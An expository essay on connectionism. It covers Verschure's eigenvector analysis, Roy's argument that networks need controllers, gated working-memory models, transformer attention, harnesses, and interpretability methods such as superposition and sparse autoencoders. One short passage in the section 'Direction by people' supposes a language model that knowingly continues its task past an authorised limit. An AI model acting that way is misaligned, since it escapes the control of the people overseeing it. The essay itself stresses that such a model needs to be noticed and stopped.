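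The result depends on the patterns being orthogonal, which means that if you multiply the numbers in any two of them, unit by unit, and add up the products, you get 0. For Louie and Dewey, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Because the patterns are orthogonal, you can't tell from an input's similarity to one of them how similar it is to the others.

To see why this matters, write L, D and H for the three patterns, and suppose that the memory stores each by adding the products of its numbers to the weights. The weight between units i and j is then aLᵢLⱼ + bDᵢDⱼ + cHᵢHⱼ, where a, b and c measure how strongly the memory has stored each pattern. In matrix notation,

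W = aLLᵀ + bDDᵀ + cHHᵀ

If Louie's pattern is the input, the result is

WL = aL(L·L) + bD(D·L) + cH(H·L) = 8aL

because L·L is 8 and the other two products are 0. So Louie's pattern comes back multiplied by 8a, which makes it an eigenvector, and the same reasoning applies to Dewey and Huey. Verschure's learning rule was more complicated, but his results fit this formula closely.

They also depended on the three strengths being different. In his model, the eigenvalues accounted for 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the total. If a and b had been equal, any mixture of Louie and Dewey, such as L + D, would also have been an eigenvector, and the method could not have distinguished the two nephews from their mixtures.

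Patterns in real tasks usually overlap, and then the result is different. The following calculation is this reference's own. Take two patterns p and q of equal length, so that p·p = q·q = n, and let their overlap p·q be some number m other than 0. Store them equally strongly, so that W = ppᵀ + qqᵀ. Then

Wp = np + mq

which is not a multiple of p, so p is no longer an eigenvector. But

W(p + q) = (n + m)(p + q)
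W(p − q) = (n − m)(p − q)

so the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two patterns.

Suppose two nephews look the same except for the colour of their caps. Three units represent their bill, feathers and shirt, and a fourth is +1 for a red cap and −1 for a blue one. Then p = (1, 1, 1, 1) and q = (1, 1, 1, −1), with n = 4 and m = 2. Their sum is (2, 2, 2, 0), with eigenvalue 6, and their difference is (0, 0, 0, 2), with eigenvalue 2. The sum represents what the nephews have in common, and the difference represents the cap. The designer presented neither the sum nor the difference as a pattern. The memory amplifies the shared features three times as much as the cap, so if p is the input, the units receive (6, 6, 6, 2).

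Verschure can correctly reply that p and q still completely determine p + q and p − q, but this is a much weaker conclusion than the one he drew. A designer who supplies the examples need not have thought of every category that the weights extract from them. Verschure's memory returned only what he had put in because he chose three orthogonal patterns and learning stored them with different strengths. What anyone, including a child, learns from examples depends on the examples, so this dependence alone doesn't show that someone else has done the learner's work.

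### Whose sense of similarity?

The designer of this memory still decided that bills and caps would each have a unit. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever based a general objection on such decisions in a 1988 article in *Cognition*. They argued that connectionist models of language had linguistic rules built into their representations, or had arbitrary devices that made them behave as if they followed rules. They called these devices TRICS, for "The Representations It Crucially Supposes". One of their targets was the past-tense network, whose designers had selected its sound features from a much larger set. Lachter and Bever argued that this selection made the relevant patterns easier to learn.

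They thought networks were still useful for learning associations between structures that something else had already represented. This is a fair description of NETtalk, whose designers had divided speech into phonemes and matched them to letters. These networks hadn't learned the structures themselves, but that doesn't show that no network could.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus raised a related problem in *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). A useful network must respond correctly to new cases of the same kind as those it was trained on, but any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, and the designer decides which similarities count. Suppose NETtalk had been trained on "gave" and "brave" but not "have", and pronounced "have" to rhyme with them. That would be a sensible generalisation from the evidence, and we would count it as a mistake only because English speakers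 pronounce the word differently.

The Dreyfuses suspected that a network would share our sense of similarity only if it had much in common with a human brain, including its size and initial connections, and perhaps only if it also had human needs and a human body. Language models make it hard to believe that the needs and body are necessary, since they often generalise as people would without having anything like a body. But they learn from enormous amounts of text by people who have both, so they may have acquired our sense of similarity from us. Asking where a network's sense of similarity comes from also helps identify what its designer supplied. NETtalk's letter codes don't make any two letters more alike than any others, but its sound codes fix in advance which sounds are alike.

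### Categories from data without labels

Networks that predict part of their own data can form categories without labelled examples. Elman gave an early demonstration in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He assigned each word its own unit in a word-predicting network, so the codes made no two words more alike than any others. The hidden activations still grouped into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into living and non-living things. Verschure's argument about NETtalk's codes can't explain this grouping. But Elman had generated the sentences from templates that already sorted the words into such classes, so he had supplied the categories through word order.

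Genomes are a better test because no one wrote them. Brixi and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a network on about nine trillion letters of DNA to predict each letter from those before it. None of its outputs represents a gene or part of one. In the network's activations, the researchers found some features that correspond to the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, and others that correspond to structural elements of proteins. Another responds to stretches of DNA that viruses have left in the genomes of bacteria.

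Protein models provide similar evidence. They learn by filling in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer in one of these models. The features matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Some features could be used to fill gaps in protein annotation databases, so the network had learned some properties that the databases' compilers had not recorded.

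These results refute the claim that a network can only return categories its designers supplied, but people still influence the process. The Evo 2 researchers chose which genomes to include, left out viruses that infect animals and plants, and concentrated the early training on regions around genes. Researchers in both projects also identified features largely by comparing them with what biologists already knew. This favours familiar categories, and they may have missed others that the network uses but that have no name. A feature can also match a known category without doing what its label suggests, as in the curvature network.

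Designers also shape what vision models learn without labels, though less obviously. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on about 1.7 billion images. This kind of training requires the network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same picture, which a program makes by cropping it or altering its colours. The network learns to distinguish many kinds of object without being told what they are. But whoever chooses the alterations decides which differences between pictures shouldn't matter, and so partly determines which pictures the network treats as similar. Photographers also help by tending to point their cameras at whole objects that interest them, whereas Edelman's newborn animal faces an unlabelled world without such help.

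A language model gets far more help than any of these. People have already divided the world into categories such as horses and debts, and the text it learns from records how they use them. The sentence "The horse ate the grass" gives the network evidence that horses are among the things that eat, even though it isn't labelled as NETtalk's examples were. Further training to follow instructions usually adds people's judgements about which answers are good. None of this requires an agent inside the network, and a child also learns most of her words from other people. But human text also contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, feelings and reasons for acting, and a language model can learn from these to give a convincing account of a mind, whether or not the account is true of its own workings.

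## Whether networks need a controller from outside

Besides its codes, NETtalk's designers chose its 80 hidden units, the size of its weight changes (the learning rate) and the number of times it would go through the text. Asim Roy, a professor of information systems at Arizona State University, thought that decisions like these exposed a flaw in connectionism as a theory of the brain. Nobody can add units to a child's brain or lower its learning rate. Roy argued that if brains learn as these networks do, some part of the brain must make the designers' decisions.

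### Roy's argument

W. P. Carey School of Business' *A new theory changes the thinking behind creating robots and smart machines* (2008) traces the dispute to 1991, when Roy told a connectionist mailing list that its theories of brain-like learning needed "magic" to work. By 1998, according to INFORMS's *BRAIN SURGEON NOT REQUIRED* (1998), his complaint was that networks needed "babysitting", because engineers had to keep supplying designs and settings. He outlined an argument from this complaint at a conference in 2000. Roy (2008), in *Connectionism, Controllers, and a Brain Theory*, developed it into a theory of the brain. It runs roughly as follows:

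1. Connectionists hold that all control in the brain is local. Each neuron adjusts its own connections, and no part of the brain tells another part how to learn.
2. A controller is a subsystem that sets the operating parameters of another subsystem, and that can do so arbitrarily, whatever signals come back to it.
3. Every connectionist learning procedure relies on a controller in this sense.
4. Nobody outside a brain can do this job for it.
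5. So if brains learn by such procedures, some parts of the brain control others, and connectionists are wrong about control.

*Professor Finally Publishes Controversial Brain Theory* (2008) reports that Roy left it to neuroscientists to find out whether the brain uses anything like back-propagation. He also did not argue for a single controller, since different ones might manage different subsystems.

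Much depends on the second premise. Roy's example is a driver, who sets a car's speed with the accelerator. One might object that the car also controls the driver, because she checks the speedometer before deciding how hard to press, so neither is in charge. Roy replies that she could close her eyes and press the pedal anyway. A blogger at Conscious Entities points out in *Controllers in the brain* (2008) that a car also keeps going without input if its driver blacks out. He concludes that the important ability is ignoring the inputs one does receive, which a driver can do and a car can't.

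This criterion gives odd results for simple devices. A thermostat always responds to the temperature, so it isn't a controller by Roy's definition, although engineers treat it as a standard example of one. A faulty switch that turns the heating on and off at random seems to count as a controller under the same definition.

The same difficulty affects Roy's main case, back-propagation. He says a supervisor tells the network about its errors, and that this supervisor could act arbitrarily and ignore the network's actual errors. Connectionists answer that the whole system responds to each error in a fixed way. The result of the step that computes t − y certainly depends on y. The programmer could replace that step, so she does meet Roy's definition. But she controls the network only as any engineer controls a machine she can rebuild, and it doesn't follow that a brain using the same procedure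 would need anything like her.

### The debates of 1997 to 2000

Roy argued his case against leading researchers at conferences in Houston in 1997 and Anchorage in 1998, and a session at Como in 2000 was the fourth in the series. Mark Bickhard, the editor of *New Ideas in Psychology*, wrote that he fully agreed with the 2008 paper. But Roy was usually outnumbered, and some people walked out of his talks.

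In the early debates he attacked two assumptions that INFORMS traces to followers of Donald Hebb. The first is that each neuron adjusts its connections by a local learning law. *A Theory of Local Learning* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2015) supports this assumption on the grounds that, in a physical network, the rule for changing a connection can depend only on quantities available at that connection, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins.

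Back-propagation doesn't meet this condition as it stands, because a hidden unit learns from errors later in the network, which don't reach it with its ordinary input. Leaving out the error signal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hidden units of the animal classifier learned by Hebb's rule alone, with activity passing only forwards. They would receive the same activity whether the designer wanted the network to sort animals by species or by diet, so they would learn the same things for both tasks. To adapt to the task, they need some information about the targets sent back to them. Baldi and Sadowski call the route this information takes the learning channel.

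Roy was right that the most successful connectionist procedure needs more than neurons that adjust themselves without outside signals. But the learning channel carries the results of fixed arithmetic, so nothing has to choose what to send. Part of the disagreement may also come from the word "local". Richards, Lajoie and their co-authors complain that researchers who propose brain-like learning rules still use the word so loosely that it is often unclear what the rules predict about real neurons.

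The second assumption was that the brain learns from each example at once and then discards it. Roy thought this made independent learning impossible. To choose its own number of hidden units, for example, a learner would have to compare how well a small network and a larger one do on the same examples, which it can't do if it has discarded them. In a conference paper, *Brain's internal mechanisms*, Roy (1999) added that a theory of learning should account for the properties that anyone can observe in all human learning.

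This is a good objection to learning without memory, which connectionists didn't have to defend. Paul Werbos, who had worked on back-propagation since the 1970s, told the Como panel he had long believed that even primitive mammals combine two learning systems. One learns slowly and generalises from both current experience and memory, and the other learns fast but generalises poorly. A memory that stores examples for later training is an extra component, but it doesn't have to understand them.

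The most common reply to Roy was that nobody held the view he was attacking. James McClelland said Roy was using a quotation from the 1986 book to misrepresent its authors' position. McClelland still thought that control emerges from populations of neurons spread over several brain areas, but had "no doubt" that some parts, especially one region of the left prefrontal cortex, play a special role in it. Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, also accepted that the brain has controllers. The blogger at Conscious Entities suspected that the book's authors had meant to deny only that the brain contains a little man who does the real work, or a central processor where all the data and instructions meet.

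In their famous sentence, they deny that a central executive is "overseeing the general flow of processing", which is compatible with one brain area sometimes controlling another. Roy's critics seem to be right about this. Roy answers that they had accepted control by individual neurons but resisted the idea that some neurons instruct others. That may be true of some of his opponents in the 1990s, but given McClelland's statement, he and Roy have little left to disagree about except how modular the controllers are.

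Roy's *Summary of panel discussion at IJCNN'2000* (2000) describes a panel in Como that discussed whether connectionism permits anyone to read rules from a network. Roy said it didn't, because a network in use takes inputs and gives outputs, and the theory has no place for a third party that inspects the weights. Yet many scientists believed that people who state a rule they follow are reading it from their own neural networks. Roy argued that by allowing such reading, these scientists had quietly abandoned connectionism for a theory in which some parts of the brain can access the insides of others.

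Most of the panel accepted that researchers can extract rules from artificial networks, but several members doubted that brains read rules from their own connections. Noel Sharkey asked why, if we could extract rules from our synapses, we couldn't extract the rules we use to ride a bicycle. He distinguished an internal method, which works from the weights or hidden activations, from an external one, which runs the network and infers rules from its inputs and outputs. He thought only the external method was a plausible account of how people might extract rules, though he called this "not a well informed answer". John Taylor proposed that people form explicit rules through language and reasoning, using different circuits from those that control skilled movements. He expected a network with such circuits could learn to talk about its explicit rules, but never about its implicit ones.

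If Sharkey and Taylor are right, the lack of anything that reads a network's weights counts in favour of connectionism as a model of people, who are also poor at reporting how their skills work. Ron Sun was more willing to agree with Roy. He said strong connectionism, which allows only networks, was dead, and recommended hybrids that also process symbols. Dan Levine objected that the question assumed a single thing called connectionism, which no longer existed.

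### A controller with nothing to understand

Even if every network has a controller, the homunculus objection fails unless that controller already has the intelligence the network was meant to explain. The learning rate is a good test of this condition, because modellers often adjusted it by hand and restarted training when a run went wrong.

A procedure can automate that work by comparing the new error with the old one after each step. If the error has fallen, it keeps the step and raises the learning rate by 10 per cent. If the error has risen, it undoes the step and halves the rate. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its error is w², and w starts at 1. The gradient is 2w, so a step changes w to w − 2ηw, where η is the learning rate. With a rate of 1.2, the first step takes w to −1.4 and the error rises from 1 to 1.96. The procedure undoes this step and tries again at 0.6, which takes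 w to −0.2 and reduces the error to 0.04. The rate then goes up to 0.66, and the next step takes w to 0.064 and the error to about 0.004.

This procedure restarts failed steps and corrects a bad setting just by checking which of two numbers is larger. It sets a parameter of the learning process, so it does at least part of the job Roy had in mind. Yet nobody would call it a homunculus, because it is the sort of simple part that is left when Dennett's division into simpler helpers ends.

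Roy might ask who chose to halve the rate rather than divide it by ten. Someone did, and if another procedure made that choice, someone would have to choose that procedure's settings. This regress is harmless because the later choices matter less and less. In the example, a modeller who started with a learning rate of 100 would lose only seven steps before the rate fell to 0.78 and the error began to drop. At some level a fixed number is good enough, and natural selection can supply one as well as a modeller can. The fourth premise of Roy's argument is therefore weaker than it looks. Nobody adjusts a brain from outside while it learns, but natural selection may have fixed many of its settings before it began.

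Roy's own research supports the same conclusion. INFORMS says that he had created learning algorithms that don't require continuing human input, and one of his papers describes an algorithm for "the Construction and Training of a Class of Multilayer Perceptrons", which are networks with hidden layers. If an algorithm can set a network's size, no intelligent supervisor is needed to do it. Roy's engineering complaint that too many networks of the time needed such a supervisor could still be correct.

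The procedure above reduces the error but doesn't choose the objective, so it can't determine whether that error is worth reducing. If the modeller had swapped the labels for horses and snakes, the learning rate would have adjusted itself just as smoothly, and the network would have learned to call every horse a snake. Inborn values like those in Edelman's theory can settle some objectives, but they can't settle which label belongs to which animal.

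### Learning what to remember

The learning rate is set during training, but a person also has to control her thinking from moment to moment, for instance by deciding what to keep in mind. In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory, the short-term store we use to hold a number in our heads. Their model included a "central executive" that directs the other parts, and critics soon asked what directs the executive.

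Thomas Hazy, Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly (2006), in *Banishing the Homunculus*, described a network that learns to make these decisions. One of its test tasks is called 1-2-AX. Symbols appear one at a time, and after each the network must press a left or right button. If the last digit it saw was 1, it should press right when an A is followed by an X. If the last digit was 2, it should press right when a B is followed by a Y. In every other case it should press left. The letters come in pairs, with A or B first and X or Y second. (The full task also includes some distracting symbols.)

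To do this, the network must remember the latest digit for a long time while it keeps replacing the latest A or B. It has several memory slots, each with a gate. When a gate opens, the slot takes in the current symbol, and when the gate stays shut, the slot keeps what it has. A short run with two slots goes like this:

| Symbol | Gate that opens | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Correct button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
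| 1 | first | 1 | empty | left |
| B | second | 1 | B | left |
| X | none | 1 | B | left |
| A | second | 1 | A | left |
| X | none | 1 | A | right |
| 2 | first | 2 | A | left |
| A | second | 2 | A | left |
| X | none | 2 | A | left |
| B | second | 2 | B | left |
| Y | none | 2 | B | right |

X appears three times, but only the second requires the right button. The pair A and X appears twice and requires different responses because the digit has changed. Each new letter would overwrite the digit if both gates opened for every symbol, and the network would store nothing if neither gate ever opened.

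In the model, the slots are patches of the prefrontal cortex, and the gates are in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The basal ganglia normally inhibit the circuit that updates a patch. "Go" neurons lift this inhibition, and "NoGo" neurons maintain it. At first the gates open more or less at random. If the outcome is then better than predicted, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go neurons that were just active. If it is worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo neurons.

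A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can train a gate to store the digit. Suppose the network always answers correctly if it has kept the digit and half the time if it has lost it. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the network's initial prediction is 0.5. After each answer, the gate's tendency to repeat what it has just done changes by 0.2 times the difference between the result and the prediction. The tendency to keep the digit therefore rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.1, each time the gate keeps it. The tendency to lose it rises by 0.1 after a correct answer and falls by 0.1 after a wrong one, so on average it doesn't change. Once successes have raised the prediction to 0.75, keeping the digit still strengthens that tendency by 0.05, while losing it weakens the tendency to lose it by an average of 0.05. The gate comes to store digits even though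 no part of the network has the information that digits determine which letters count.

The problem is harder in the real model, because several symbols may come between storing the 1 and the answer that shows it was worth storing. The network handles this delay by learning which contents of memory tend to precede success. Storing such a symbol then triggers dopamine almost immediately, which reinforces the gate's action before the answer is given.

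This is good evidence that a mechanism can learn control during operation. The designers provided the gates and slots, decided which buttons were correct and arranged for correct answers to count as good, but they didn't specify what the gates should store. The model also fits Roy's conclusion, since one part of the network does control another. It doesn't fit his view of what that implies, because the controlling part is itself a set of simple units whose connections change through learning.

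Brain researchers still debate the homunculus in executive control. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) presents a model of how neurons might handle symbols, and answers two complaints that it calls the control homunculus critique. The first is that theorists seldom explain how neural tissue could carry out executive control, and the paper responds by specifying a circuit. The second is that central control seems out of place in an organ as distributed as the brain. The four neurons that represent the model's control states can't control anything by themselves, even though they look like a centre, because most of the work of detecting and resolving a control state happens in their connections with other groups of neurons. The circuit answers the first complaint in principle, but doesn't show that the brain contains it.

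*Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks* (2017) suggests that, across the brain as a whole, distributed and perhaps overlapping networks can usefully blur the boundary between controllers and processors. That boundary is still fairly sharp in the 1-2-AX model, with gates on one side and slots on the other, but it almost disappears in the networks behind current language models.

### Attention as routing

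These networks are called transformers, and Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced them in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer has to decide which earlier words matter for the word it is processing. It does so by a calculation called attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word starts as a list of numbers, which the network multiplies by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists, called the query, key and value. The query roughly describes what information is relevant to the word, the key describes what information the word can provide, and the value is the information passed on. Q, K and V collect these lists for all the words. Multiplying a query by a key, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score, which is high when the two match. Long lists tend to give large scores, so the formula divides each score by the square root of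 d, the length of a key. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each word is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Compare "Ann dropped the glass because it was wet" with "Ann dropped the glass because she was tired". For simplicity, the pronoun attends only to "Ann", "glass" and itself, d is 4, and the scores are invented:

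| Word | Score for "it" | Weight | Score for "she" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.67 |
| glass | 4 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.24 |
| the pronoun | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

For "it", the scores divided by √4 are 1, 2 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "glass" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Most of the information that reaches "it" therefore comes from "glass", and most of what reaches "she" comes from "Ann". Changing one word has redirected the information. The words' activations determined the route, through weights that the network learned by predicting text, and no separate part of the network had to inspect the sentence and choose the route.

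Attention can't ignore its inputs, so by Roy's definition it isn't a controller. It still sends the right information to the right place at the right time, which one might have expected a controller to do. Designers choose how many layers a transformer has and how many attention calculations run in parallel in each layer. Gradient steps then determine what information each calculation picks out.

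Attention also changes the 1-2-AX problem. The gated network has to select what to store when a symbol arrives, before it is clear what will be needed. A transformer can keep all the earlier symbols and look back for the latest digit when an X appears. But it may have to compare each word with every word before it. A text of 1,000 words needs about half a million comparisons, and one ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. A transformer can therefore only take in a limited amount of text, called its context. When a task produces a longer record than that, something outside the network has to select what to keep, which is the same problem the gate had to solve.

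### People and models as designers

According to the summary of a July 2007 National Science Foundation workshop, quoted in *Professor Finally Publishes Controversial Brain Theory*, nearly every approach to machine learning needed a human supervisor to design the architecture, select the examples and decide how to represent them, choose the learning algorithm and its settings, decide when to stop, and choose how to measure success. These tasks resemble those of Roy's controllers. Roy drew a much stronger conclusion, that connectionism "can never create autonomous learning machines".

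For the largest language models, people still do or oversee everything on the workshop's list. They have automated some of the details. Common training procedures adjust the step size for each weight, and the prediction targets come from the text itself. But people decide that a model should predict text, and they decide which of its answers later training should reward.

Suppose a language model made more of these decisions, choosing the number of layers and the learning rate for a new network. The new network would still have a controller, and Roy could fairly point out that one network was instructing another, as he thought some parts of a brain must instruct others. But the controller would itself be a trained network, and the new network would depend on people indirectly, through those who trained the language model and set its aims.

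Such an arrangement would undermine the claim that only a person could be the controller, but not the claim that a new network depends on something outside it. An infant's brain also depends on outside things, including its parents and its evolutionary history, and nobody concludes that the infant's thinking really belongs to them.

### What a harness contributes

A language model in use also has software around it. At a minimum, a short program uses the model's probabilities to pick the next piece of text, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again. For longer tasks, a more elaborate program called a harness passes the model its observations, carries out the actions it chooses and determines how much of the record it sees at each step. A critic in Roy's position could ask whether the harness is the real controller.

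An invented example shows what would settle the matter. A model attempts 100 interactive puzzles whose rules it must discover by acting. It solves 60 with a simple harness and 95 with a harness that manages the record more carefully.

The gap shows that the software makes a large difference to what the whole system can do, so the higher score doesn't measure the network alone. But the software didn't necessarily solve the puzzles. Suppose the model discovers at step 3 that touching a blue square opens a door, and needs this fact at step 400. A harness that drops the oldest part of the record to save space will lose the fact, and the model will have to discover it again. A harness that first has the model summarise the record may preserve it. The second harness follows a simple rule about when to request a summary, and the model determines what goes in it.

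In a case like that, the outside software would resemble a notebook more than a homunculus. People also do better at long problems with paper, and we don't credit the paper with the solution. But a harness could instead contain rules for exploring puzzles that its designers had worked out themselves, and then some of the intelligence would be theirs, as the understanding of requests was Winograd's in SHRDLU. We can't tell from the two scores alone which case we have. A better test would put much weaker models in the same harness. If they also solved nearly all the puzzles, the harness would account for most of the success, and if they still failed, the ability would depend mainly on the stronger model. Researchers could also let the stronger model write its own program for managing the record, to see whether it could take over this part of the designers' job.

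Provided that the simple harness gave no hints about the rules, even the lower score would show that the model can choose a course of action without a person or specialised program steering each move. If the better harness helped only by preserving the record, the gap between the scores would show that the model depends on outside help to keep track of what it has found out. The gates in the 1-2-AX network learned to do the same job, so in principle it need not be done from outside.

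### Direction by people

Whether a network needs a controller to work is a separate question from whether people should direct it. Roy wanted machines that could learn without human intervention, and hoped for robots that would do chores, drive tanks and perform basic medical services. As such machines get better at working on their own, it becomes more important that they do only what people have authorised.

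The blogger at Conscious Entities imagined a car that ignores the steering wheel, turns down a side road and drives into a filling station. He thought we might then begin to credit the car with intelligence, and by Roy's criterion it would no longer be a subservient system. A language model that does something nobody has authorised is only partly like this car. It can overstep a limit because it has misjudged where the limit lies, or because it continues with its task past a limit it has identified correctly. Only the second case resembles a driver who ignores the speedometer. In both cases someone has to notice and be able to stop the model, for instance by shutting it down, although the model does not need this kind of control to function.

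## Whether researchers can explain a trained network

Anyone deciding whether to stop a language model would like to know why it behaves as it does. A list of its weights won't explain this, just as it didn't for the past-tense network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

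Researchers try to close the gap by looking for meaningful patterns in a network's activations. They are then doing the reader's job, so one may suspect that they put the meaning there themselves. In an older method that raises this concern, a researcher labels sentences as past or present tense and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the network's activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about tense, but the researcher chose that category and the network may not use it. According to Barez and colleagues, work of this kind between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations, and researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding it there.

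### Three features in two units

Researchers can seldom explain a language model by looking instead at what each unit responds to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The hidden units of the sonar classifier, which could encode several features at once, were an early case.

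The likely reason is that networks store more features than they have units. Suppose two units have to record whether a text mentions horses, debts or rain. They can do this if each topic has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for horses, (−0.5, 0.87) for debts and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. A later unit reads a topic by using that topic's two numbers as its weights, and its net input is the reading.

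| Topics in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for horses | Reading for debts | Reading for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horses | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| debts | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| rain | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| horses and debts | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When one topic is present, the other two readings are negative, so a unit that outputs 0 for negative numbers gives exactly the right answer. When two are present, the readings for those two drop to 0.5. When all three are present, the directions cancel and both units are at 0, as if the text mentioned none of them. If each topic independently occurs in one text in a hundred, two or more occur together in about 3 texts in 10,000, so the arrangement nearly always works. If each occurred in half of all texts, it would fail half the time.

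Neither unit alone is enough to tell which topic a text is about, even when only one topic is present. Unit 1 is −0.5 for both debts and rain, and unit 2 is 0 both for horses and for a text about none of the three.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn arrangements like this, which they called superposition. They had a network store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have much more room, because although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially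 with n. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes the difficulty of defining a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is a feature, though it looks like a mixture of two. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has discovered and people haven't. The paper's preferred definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, though the paper describes this as slightly circular.

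### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a researcher needs a way to find the directions without choosing them herself. A popular method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations x from one layer of the network under study, converts them into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are 0, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

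x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each number in z measures how strongly one feature is present, each column of D is that feature's direction, and training sets E, D, b and c. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the numbers in z and multiplies the total by λ, which the researcher picks, so every active feature adds to the loss. (Researchers also usually hold each direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the numbers in z smaller.)

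If the autoencoder has learned the horse, debt and rain directions, a text about any one of these topics needs one feature at strength 1, and the penalty is λ. If its features lie along the two units instead, with separate features for each unit's positive and negative values, a text about debts, at (−0.5, 0.87), needs two features with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, and the penalty is 1.37λ. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, so the loss is lower for the one that matches the topics.

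The same arithmetic can also give the wrong answer. A text about horses and debts is at (0.5, 0.87). Describing it as horses plus debts adds 2λ to the loss, but a single feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would add only λ. If such texts are common and the autoencoder has an unused feature, training may produce a single feature for "horses and debts", even though the network stores the topics separately. The features a researcher finds therefore depend on the loss function as well as on the network.

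By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on networks with billions of weights. In a more recent experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the twelfth of 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, or 32 for every dimension of the layer, and was trained on 500 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then measured how well an English description of a feature could predict when it would be active. A language model wrote the descriptions, because writing so many by hand would take too long.

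### Labels written by another model

The researchers picked 200 features at random from each autoencoder. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated the feature and prompted it for a short description. They then gave a separate instance of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and prompted it to identify which ones did. For one common type of autoencoder, it classified 90 per cent of the passages correctly on average.

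We can use a second network to label the first network's features without understanding the second, so this procedure doesn't restart the regress by requiring a third, provided the labels are only meant to tell a person what a feature responds to. We can check whether a label predicts the feature's activations, just as we can check a weather forecast without knowing how the forecaster made it. This test works whether the label comes from a person, another model or a model trained to describe its own features. The labels can't, however, explain how anything in a network comes to have a meaning, because the labelling model already uses meaningful English.

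A label can score well on this check and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of Texas, but only in passages about law, and the label reads "Texas". If one random passage in a hundred mentions Texas, the label will correctly sort all 50 active passages and, on average, 49.5 of the 50 others, for a score of 99.5 per cent. The test would have to include passages that mention Texas but aren't about law to show that the label is too broad. The describer and the judge were also the same model, so they may have shared misunderstandings.

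In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes started from automated feature labels but generally found human ones more reliable. People also get labels wrong, and the same researchers thought one feature was about sums that end in 5 when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Even an accurate label may describe something the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They made one version by replacing all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and another by keeping the trained codes for words and randomising everything else. A third version was the models before training. They trained sparse autoencoders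 on each version and had a 70-billion-weight Llama model label 100 features from each autoencoder.

In many cases, particularly in the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control version where the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about horses, but it still treats the word "horse" consistently. Suppose its input is a combination of a few features, x = Dz. Multiplying by any matrix of weights W gives

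Wx = (WD)z

so the same few features are still present, along new directions. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature for "horse" that training did nothing to create. This is only part of the story, since real networks also apply activation functions, and Heap and colleagues leave the full explanation open. They suggest that random networks may also make their activations sparser than the input.

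This resembles Verschure's argument about NETtalk, where the designer's codes for the sounds already separated vowels from consonants. Here the readable structure comes from language instead, but in both cases a researcher could mistake it for something the network had learned.

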